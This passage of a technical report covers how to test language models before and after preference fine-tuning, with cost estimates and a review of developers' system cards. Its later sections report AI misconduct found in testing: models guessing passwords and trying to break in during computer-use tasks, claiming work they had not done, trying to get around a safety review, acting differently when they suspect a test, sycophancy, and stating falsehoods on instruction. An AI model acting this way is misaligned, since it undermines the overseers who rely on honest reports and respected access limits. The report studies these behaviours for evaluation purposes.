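| TRL | Metrics on the training pairs | Metrics on held-out pairs, saved answers, custom scores | Ready-made behavioural tests |
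| Tinker | Metrics on the training pairs | Tests during DPO: not found (documented for SFT and reinforcement learning) | Inspect tests after training |
| Open Instruct | Metrics on the training pairs | Tests during DPO: not found | Separate evaluation jobs |

### Ready-made behavioural tests

Several open libraries run tests on finished models. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, lists EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and Ai2's OLMES, among others. Inspect is especially useful after preference fine-tuning because it has many behavioural tests. The UK AI Security Institute counts more than 200 ready-made evaluations for it. The companion library, described in the institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), had its latest release on November 23.

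The next table matches the checks from sections 3 to 7 with tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, the catalogue for Inspect. "Absent" means that a part is missing according to the documentation.

| Check | Ready-made tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | SimpleQA (4,326 factual questions) | Expected calibration error: not found |
| Admitting ignorance | AbstentionBench (39,558 questions) | No penalty for wrong answers: not found |
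| Sycophancy | Sycophancy Eval, PersistBench | Tests of feedback on users' work: absent from Sycophancy Eval |
| Harmful compliance | StrongREJECT (324 prompts), FORTRESS (500), AgentHarm (176 tasks with tools) | Results depend on the judge |
| Over-refusal | XSTest (250 harmless questions) | Few questions per topic |
| Values | MORU (201 moral dilemmas), a set of personality tests | Neither measures political stances |
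| Variety of opinions | Not found among the safeguard tests | The whole test |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Sycophancy Eval* covers less than its name suggests. It is an unofficial version of a published test and includes only one of its several parts. The model answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the test checks the second answer. Objections differ so much in their effect (section 4) that testing only one could easily miss a change. PersistBench adds a test of sycophancy caused by stored memories of the user, which is a separate risk (section 4).

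The catalogue lists the size of XSTest as 250, which matches the number of harmless questions alone. A developer who runs it with the default settings may therefore measure only over-refusal, and should check that the unsafe questions run too.

The catalogue says SimpleQA's questions can measure calibration as well as factual accuracy, but a test that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't record the model's confidence. According to Lambert, developers usually score pretrained models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Since about 2024, the standard for post-trained models has been to generate an answer and check whether it matches the correct one. This is closer to real use, but it discards the probabilities needed to measure calibration.

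Fixed tests also can't cover everything a user might do in a long conversation. Anthropic's open tools Petri and Bloom use language models to create long conversations for testing. In Petri, one model follows a short written instruction, plays the user and simulates any tools, and another model grades the transcript. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and generates scenarios meant to bring it out. A developer could use Petri to look for unexpected problems and Bloom to measure how common one of them is. To compare the model before and after fine-tuning, the developer should give both checkpoints the same starting scenarios, although the conversations will soon diverge.

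### Comparing two checkpoints

Most evaluation tools score one model at a time. For instance, Inspect's example command for XSTest (Röttger et al.) specifies a single model. The developer has to run it once for each checkpoint and then match up the answers to do the prompt-by-prompt comparison from section 9.

Thinking Machines' *Benchmarks Guide* includes a short loop that runs the same tests on the starting model, an intermediate checkpoint and the final one. The loop prints only the overall scores, but Tinker also saves each answer with an identifier computed from the question, so a developer can match questions across checkpoints even if their order has changed.

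Tinker reports two scores because some answers hit the length limit or fail with an error. The main score counts these as wrong, and the other leaves them out. In one example from the guide, the scores are 81.7% and 95.6%, so about 15% of the answers were incomplete. The difference matters after preference fine-tuning, which often makes answers longer. Suppose both checkpoints get 90% of their completed answers right, but the SFT checkpoint completes 98% of its answers and the DPO checkpoint only 90%. The main score would drop from 88% to 81% even though accuracy on completed answers had not changed. The score for completed answers is also biased, because it leaves out the questions that needed the longest answers, so developers should look at both.

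Ai2's *olmo-eval*, released in June 2026, compares two checkpoints' answers question by question. It reports the standard error of each score and the smallest difference that the test can reliably distinguish from noise. It supports multi-turn conversations, and developers can add a basic test with a short definition or put a thin wrapper around an existing one.

These error estimates matter even for familiar benchmarks. Lambert reports that when Ai2 ran 14 models three times each while developing Olmo 3, IFEval scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 points between runs. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 1.24 points. A change of up to about 2.4 points on IFEval, the one test in Tinker's older DPO guide, could therefore come from sampling alone.

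The software that serves the model can matter far more. Lambert describes three bugs in one serving engine that kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20%. After the bugs were fixed, the same model's success rate was 99.9%. A developer who updates the serving software between testing the SFT and DPO checkpoints could mistake the effect of a bug fix for an effect of training.

### A worked example for a 7B model

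Suppose a developer has an SFT checkpoint with 7 billion parameters and wants to run DPO with TRL. They hold out some preference pairs and add a callback that saves answers to 50 varied prompts. During training, they watch the chosen reward as well as the margin and read some of the saved answers. These checks are enough to catch a badly broken run early.

After training, they test both checkpoints with the same chat template, serving software and settings:

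| Check | Test for each checkpoint | What the developer must write |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 14,042 MMLU questions | Code to read the probabilities of A to D and calculate ECE and AUROC |
| Agreement | 1,000 questions with 11 objections each, plus 500 valid corrections | The objections, corrections and scoring |
| Praise | 400 pieces of work, half excellent and half flawed | The collection and the judge's instructions |
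| Harmful compliance | StrongREJECT, FORTRESS and XSTest's unsafe questions (1,024 prompts) | A rule for partial compliance |
| Over-refusal | XSTest's 250 harmless questions and 750 from the product | The 750 questions |
| Opinions and variety | 200 contested questions with 16 answers each | The questions, stance labels and measure of variety |
| Unexpected changes | 1,500 everyday prompts | The search for differences from section 8 |

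Some tests can use the same outputs. One run of MMLU gives the probabilities for the calibration test. It also identifies questions that both checkpoints answer correctly, for use with the objections, and questions that both answer wrongly, for use with the corrections. The 16 answers to each contested question show the model's usual stance and how much that stance varies.

The developer should hold back FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts written by experts, until they have chosen a checkpoint. Before then, they can use StrongREJECT to guide their decisions, so that FORTRESS remains a held-out test.

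Developers should also check whether their test questions appear in the training data. Lambert notes that the Tülu 3 team found questions from TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, in UltraFeedback. TRL's introductory DPO example uses UltraFeedback, and Tinker offers it as a built-in option. A developer who follows either guide should therefore not rely on TruthfulQA to test the resulting model.

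These checks are cheap to run. Excluding the single-letter replies, each checkpoint generates 7,124 answers, for a total of 14,248 across the two. If an answer averages 500 tokens and one GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second, this takes about an hour. Even if the MMLU questions, objections and loading time triple that, the GPU would cost about $9 at $3 an hour.

Judging costs more. Suppose judging each answer takes 1,000 input tokens, including the judge's instructions, and 100 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, judging all 14,248 answers costs about $43. Checking 500 pairs of answers for each of 20 possible unexpected changes would add about $40, if each comparison takes 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. These prices are assumptions, but the total would stay under $1,000 even if they were ten times higher.

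People's time is the larger expense. If 5% of the 2,024 prompts in the two refusal tests get a different verdict after training, someone has to read the answers from before and after, about 200 in total. Reading those and a random sample of another 200 takes nearly seven hours at a minute each. Writing the missing tests could take several days, but the developer can reuse them after every later run. A second DPO run with another random seed, which section 9 recommends for judging a dataset or method, would add the cost of training again.

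This example leaves out most tests of long tasks with tools, which are much more expensive. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern suite of them can cost more than $100,000. A developer whose model will use tools could start with AgentHarm's 176 tasks and add some harmless tasks with the same tools to check that the model hasn't simply lost skill.

### Should trainers include these tests?

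There are good reasons to keep the code for these tests separate from training libraries. Ai2 created OLMES in 2024 because researchers were using different prompt formats to score the same models on the same benchmarks, so their results often couldn't be reproduced. If every training library came with its own version of a sycophancy test, that problem would return. A separate evaluator can also test models from any source, including an SFT checkpoint trained with different software.

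Using separate tools for training and testing also makes it less likely that one mistake will affect both. If a library formats conversations incorrectly and then tests the model with the same incorrect format, the model may score well and still fail in a product that uses the correct format.

The strongest reason is that a test can become less informative once it is easy to train on. In Tinker, the same code can define a task for both reinforcement learning and evaluation, and Lambert sees the field moving towards this kind of sharing. Sharing code saves work and ensures that training and testing measure the same thing. But it also lets a developer easily turn a test into a reward, after which a high score may only show that the model has learned to satisfy that particular grader. Even a test used only to pick checkpoints is no longer held out (section 6).

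A drawback of separate evaluation is that many developers will run only the checks their training library runs for them. They may also pay for a whole run before learning about a problem that a callback counting refusals on 100 prompts could have revealed in the first hour.

Evaluation code can be separate from the trainer and still run automatically. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* already describes using the two kinds of tool together, with TRL to train an agent and Inspect to test it on held-out tasks. By default, a DPO trainer could track a few checks that need little compute during training, then have an outside evaluator test the starting and final checkpoints on prompts that the trainer never uses. Developers could still turn this off, but they would no longer skip the tests just by following the introductory example.

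## What developers report

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of its tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's account of the failure shows what a developer can miss before a launch. Some developers now test much more, according to their system cards, the reports they publish with new models.

### The GPT-4o update

The update finished rolling out on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early use for two days, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

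Before the launch, OpenAI had used four kinds of check:

- **Offline tests** of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff, who talked to the model and judged how it felt to use.
- **Safety tests**, mostly of whether a malicious user could do direct harm. These could block a launch. Tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.
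- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It launched the model on the strength of the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' concerns.

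The A/B test was a poor check on this update because training had used the same kind of feedback. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward answers that agree with them, they will push the model towards agreement during training and then approve of the result in the test. Section 2 described the same problem with an LLM judge that both labels the training data and scores the finished model.

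An A/B test can also miss serious harm in a small share of conversations. Suppose 2% of conversations are about personal crises, and the new model does worse in all of them but wins 55% of the comparisons in the rest. Its overall win rate is still about 54%. The measured rate could be even higher, since a person in a crisis may prefer the answer that validates a bad decision. OpenAI wrote that it had not focused on personal advice at the time, although many people had begun to ask for it.

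OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The arithmetic from section 1 shows how this can happen. Suppose an agreeing answer originally scores 0.20 lower than a correcting one, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.08. With any one change, the agreeing answer still scores 0.12 lower, and with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.30. With all three, it scores 0.04 higher and training multiplies the odds by 1.49. Testing each change separately for sycophancy would have shown a model that agreed less than the one it started from, so only a test of the combined model would have revealed the problem.

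OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite users to try a model before launch, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

A sycophancy score alone wouldn't be enough to keep the second of those promises. OpenAI had a warning in April 2025 and released the model anyway, so the rule for acting on the warning was what mattered. If a system card gives a score but not the threshold that would have blocked the launch, readers can't tell whether the test could have changed the decision.

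### OLMo 3's scores at each stage

Ai2 publishes more about its training stages than most developers do. Ettinger and colleagues report results after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for both sizes of OLMo 3's Think and Instruct versions. Ai2 also released the checkpoints and the training data.

In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the AlpacaEval 2 score (section 2) roughly doubled during the DPO stage, while the average safety score barely changed. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores suggest that it became less safe. Someone who looked only at the smaller model's results would conclude that DPO had made the model much better at chat with almost no loss of safety.

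A safety average can stay the same while a model refuses fewer harmful requests, because such averages often also count how many harmless requests it answers. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, for an average of 85%. If DPO makes it more compliant, it might refuse 84% and answer 86%, and the average would still be 85%. Goodfire found this pattern in models trained on OLMo 3's preference data (section 6).

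Neither score would reveal the changes that other researchers later found in OLMo 3 7B after DPO. The model abandoned correct answers more often (32% of the time, up from about 12%), ranked safety-related values lower and gave less varied answers (sections 4 and 7). A model can change in these ways and still score higher on AlpacaEval, and an LLM judge that sees one answer to each prompt can't detect that the model gives everyone a similar answer.

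They went undetected in the report because of its choice of benchmarks. Its opening results table compares the flagship model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with nine others on 16 benchmarks. Fifteen cover math, reasoning, coding, instruction-following and knowledge, and the last is AlpacaEval. None tests safety, sycophancy or the range of a model's opinions. Ettinger and colleagues write that the Think models improved at each stage, but those abilities can improve while other behaviour gets worse.

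Ai2 also selected its published checkpoints from several runs of each post-training stage, which used different learning rates and other settings. If it used benchmark scores to choose among the runs, the chosen runs' scores will be slightly too high (section 6), and behaviour that nobody scored did not affect the choice.

Even so, Ai2's openness let researchers at Stanford trace the rise in sycophancy to the choice of teacher models (section 4), although the published scores didn't show the rise. With only the finished model, the researchers could have measured its sycophancy but not explained it.

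### What Anthropic's cards measure

Anthropic's recent system cards cover far more behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. These are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the public version. The table compares some of the model's results with those of the previous version, Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The results are for the model without a system prompt, except where the table mentions claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

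| Test | Version 5 | Version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.94% (±0.21) | 94.67% (±0.73) |
| The same, on claude.ai | 99.54% (±0.07) | 99.53% (±0.08) |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0% |
| The same, on claude.ai | 0.59% (±0.08) | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm | 58% (±14) | 60% (±14) |
| Political even-handedness | 94.9% | 98.3% |
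| Political prompts refused | 5.1% | 2.1% |

The first row measures whether an answer helped with the harm, which is more informative than whether it was a refusal (section 5). The score fell only 2.3 points, from a score in the nineties, but the share of answers that the grader flagged rose by 74%, from 3.1% to 5.3%. The fall is also larger than chance would explain. If the margins are 95% intervals, the true fall was probably between 1.5 and 3 points.

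Anthropic compares the result with that of Opus 5, its most recent release at the time, and attributes most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model would decline the explicit request but then add practical details meant to reduce the danger. In one case, it refused to name a dose for injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic says it grades strictly and that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. Readers can use the topic breakdown and the example to decide how much the decline worries them.

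On claude.ai, the system prompt makes the two versions practically identical. But a company that builds a product on the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) doesn't get that prompt automatically, so the rise in flagged answers affects its product until it adds its own safeguards.

An over-refusal rate of 0% mostly shows that the test has become too easy. The previous version had already reached 0.01%, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Harder prompts can still reveal over-refusal, as the biology questions in section 5 did with Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 also has separate classifiers that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that they will stop some harmless uses, and a blocked request affects the user the same way a refusal does, even if the model itself would have answered.

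In the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the two versions had similar scores, and Anthropic describes its new model as comparable to the old one. The margins of error are too wide to establish that, because they are consistent with anything from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 22. Reporting them lets readers see this, which is good practice, but the evidence falls well short of the non-inferiority test in section 9.

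Anthropic's even-handedness test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help but take opposing political sides, and another Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough. Anthropic counts refusals separately, so readers can see if a model looks fair only because it declines political questions. The test doesn't measure which side the model takes when nobody asks it to argue for one, how varied its opinions are, or how it ranks values such as honesty and kindness.

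Anthropic uses the public questions from AA-Omniscience (section 3) to test whether the model abstains when it can't answer correctly. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was nearly the same. If the two models did equally well on the questions they both answered, only about half of Mythos 5.1's additional answers were right. The card has no section on calibration, which is typical of recent reports (section 3).

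The net score of 0.57 also shows why readers shouldn't combine figures from different reports. On Artificial Analysis's scale it would be 57, but the firm's own score for Fable 5.1 is 43. Anthropic used only the public questions and tested the Mythos version. Either difference could have affected the result, so both scores may be correct.

### Sycophancy in a broad audit

Anthropic now measures sycophancy before launch, which OpenAI failed to do in 2025. Anthropic's automated audit uses about 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by people. Claude models play users, simulate tools and try to provoke bad behaviour in roughly 4,100 sessions for each model tested. A judge then rates every session on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic than earlier models.

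The score combines excessive praise, agreement and apology, which can change separately (section 4). It also covers every session, including many that give the model little opportunity to be sycophantic. Suppose 200 of the 4,100 sessions give the model an opportunity to flatter the user, and the rest score 1 out of 10. If the average in those 200 sessions rose from 3 to 5, the overall average would rise only from 1.10 to 1.20. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and recommends using them to compare models. But the sessions with little opportunity for sycophancy also shrink the differences between models, so it would help to publish a separate score for sessions in which users seek approval or object to a correct answer.

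Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on a measure that Anthropic calls "wet blanket" (being too discouraging, dismissive or moralising), possibly because it is less sycophantic. These results don't show whether it criticises good work or rejects valid corrections more often, but a test with both right and wrong objections would.

The audit and a narrower test also gave different results on honesty. The audit rated Mythos 5.1 as somewhat more honest than earlier models, but it was less honest than other recent Claude models on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow a system prompt that told it to make a false claim, such as that the moon landing was a hoax, when it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. Anthropic reports both results and explains the difference, whereas an overall honesty score could have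 hidden the decline.

A Claude judge may also favour Claude. Anthropic tested this by having models grade bad behaviour after telling them that either another Claude model or another company's model had produced it. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told the behaviour was Claude's. This bias is small, but as large as the change in the example above. It would mostly cancel out when comparing two Claude models, but not when comparing Claude with a competitor. The judge in this audit was Mythos 5, which had shown no clear bias of this kind.

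### Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and the effect of test awareness

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it has the best audit scores of any model to date. The more detailed summary in the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is more mixed. In tests of coding and computer use without the released product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A single shift towards compliance could explain both results.

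Its answers to single harmful requests were slightly less safe than Opus 5's, again mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In long conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. It was slightly more even-handed on political prompts and rarely refused harmless requests. A single safety score would show very little of this.

Anthropic has also extended its audit to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. New scenarios make the audit harder to pass by accident, because developers can't have used scores on them to choose earlier checkpoints. They also change the same model's scores from one card to the next. Anthropic therefore retests older models on the updated audit, so readers can compare models within one card but not across cards.

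Better coverage doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Using tools that read the model's internal activations, Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

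cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. It could do either. In the earlier card, Anthropic describes transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it and behaved well, and others in which it decided that the setting was fake and complied with a harmful request for which it expected the test to want a refusal.

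Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the transcripts in which test awareness affects its choices and in 6% of the rest. If the share of affected transcripts rises from 35% to 43%, the measured misbehaviour rate falls from 4.6% to 4.3%. The rise distorts the comparison between models only slightly, but both figures are well below the 6% that would apply if the model never suspected a test. If awareness made the model behave worse, the measured rates would be too high instead. Developers can estimate the effect by retesting the model on more realistic versions of the same scenarios, or with its internal signs of awareness suppressed.

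### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the alignment section six days later. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training and how one of them, a "honeypot" that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, was related to the training. Readers need this information to judge whether a test was held out (section 6).

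The revision also expanded the discussion of limitations. OpenAI now states that finding no failures in these tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and gaps in monitoring. The expanded discussion fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to explain known limitations, although it was added after the launch.

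*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, summarises some of the results. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra produced about half as many serious signs of misalignment as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol tried to get around an automatic safety review 5% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also claimed much less often than Sol to have done work it hadn't done.

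Those tests are useful for a model that writes code with little supervision. They are of little use for detecting the 2025 failure, in which GPT-4o agreed too readily with people who asked for advice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the launch, begins with cybersecurity because Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest risk level in that area. Developers give most attention to the gravest dangers, but the GPT-4o update wasn't dangerous in that way, and the safety tests that could have blocked it focused mainly on malicious users.

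### Previous release or previous stage

The table lists the main results discussed above and the models that the developers used for comparison.

| Model | Results relevant to preference fine-tuning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Both refusal rates, abstention, sycophancy, even-handedness, honesty under pressure | Earlier releases |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | Both refusal rates, long conversations, even-handedness, malicious agent tasks | Earlier releases |
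| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Misbehaviour in coding tasks, honeypots, false claims of finished work | The previous release |
| Ai2's OLMo 3 Instruct | Capability benchmarks, AlpacaEval, a safety average | Its own SFT and DPO checkpoints |

The two commercial developers test more kinds of behaviour, and Ai2 shows more clearly when a change happened. None of the three fully compares behaviour across training stages.

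Developers have good reasons to test only finished models. Nobody outside the company uses the SFT checkpoint, and a problem that appears at one training stage and disappears at the next never reaches users. Someone deciding whether to upgrade from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 wants to know how those two differ, including the effects of system prompts and classifiers. Leading commercial models also go through many rounds of training by several methods (section 1), so there may be no single right checkpoint to use as the baseline.

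Comparisons between releases have a weakness even for users, because the result depends on which earlier model is used. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in Anthropic's audit but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Small declines can also add up. If each of five releases is one point less safe than the last, and each test has a margin of error of two points, a developer could truthfully report no significant change in every card even though safety had fallen by five points in total. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing several earlier models in the same table.

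More importantly, comparing only releases hides which training stage caused a change. Suppose the old release answers harmful requests safely 97% of the time. The new model scores 99% after SFT, 93% after preference fine-tuning and 97% after a final round of safety training. Comparing the two releases would show no change, so the developer would have no reason to examine the preference data, which lowered the score by six points. If the developer shortened the final round for the next model, the score could fall again.

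In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both did worse than Opus 5 on illegal drugs. The two models may have shared some training data or a reward that favoured practical advice, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Other developers can't learn what to avoid from either result. Safety scores from before and after each training stage would narrow down the possible explanations.

Anthropic publishes some findings from within training, which can help show where a behavior came from. Mythos 5.1 often mentions a grader while it works on training tasks, even when the prompt doesn't mention one. This habit probably came mostly from a stage before reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly. In long coding tasks, the model already mentioned graders in most attempts when reinforcement learning began, and the rate stayed roughly level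 afterwards. Anthropic separated long attempts from short ones because graders come up more often in long ones and the typical length changed during training.

Another finding, which led to a repair, came early in the Mythos 5.1 run, when staff noticed that some computer-use tasks were rewarding destructive behaviour. A few of the tasks began at a login screen but supplied no password, so a model could earn reward by guessing a common one. Anthropic then built a test from computer-use tasks that hadn't shown this problem in training. Mythos 5.1 and every released Claude model Anthropic tried attempted to guess login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of breaking in.

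Anthropic checked all of its computer-use tasks, found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed those from future runs until it could fix them. A test of the finished model would have shown that Claude guesses passwords, but finding out why required the training records. Although this was reinforcement learning on computer tasks rather than preference fine-tuning, OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward in much the same way (section 1).

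Cost isn't a convincing reason to leave out the earlier checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training OLMo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour for each GPU. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days, which comes to roughly $440,000 at the same rate. The tests in section 10's example would cost less than $1,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and even ten times that would be a small part of the post-training cost. Commercial models cost more to test, particularly on long tasks with tools, but a developer could run the expensive tests only on the final model and the cheaper ones at every stage.

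Secrecy is a more plausible reason. Competitors could use detailed scores for each stage to learn which parts of a training recipe work. Commercial cards already reveal very little about training. The Fable 5.1 card describes everything after pretraining as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no meaningful difference in the training summary of its successor.

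A developer could still explain regressions without revealing the details of its training method. When it reports in a model card that a model has become less safe on some topic, it could also state which kind of training came just before the decline and whether it has confirmed the cause by retraining. A sentence such as "The fall appeared during preference fine-tuning, and we have not yet found the data responsible" would help other developers decide where to look in their own training runs, while revealing almost nothing to competitors.
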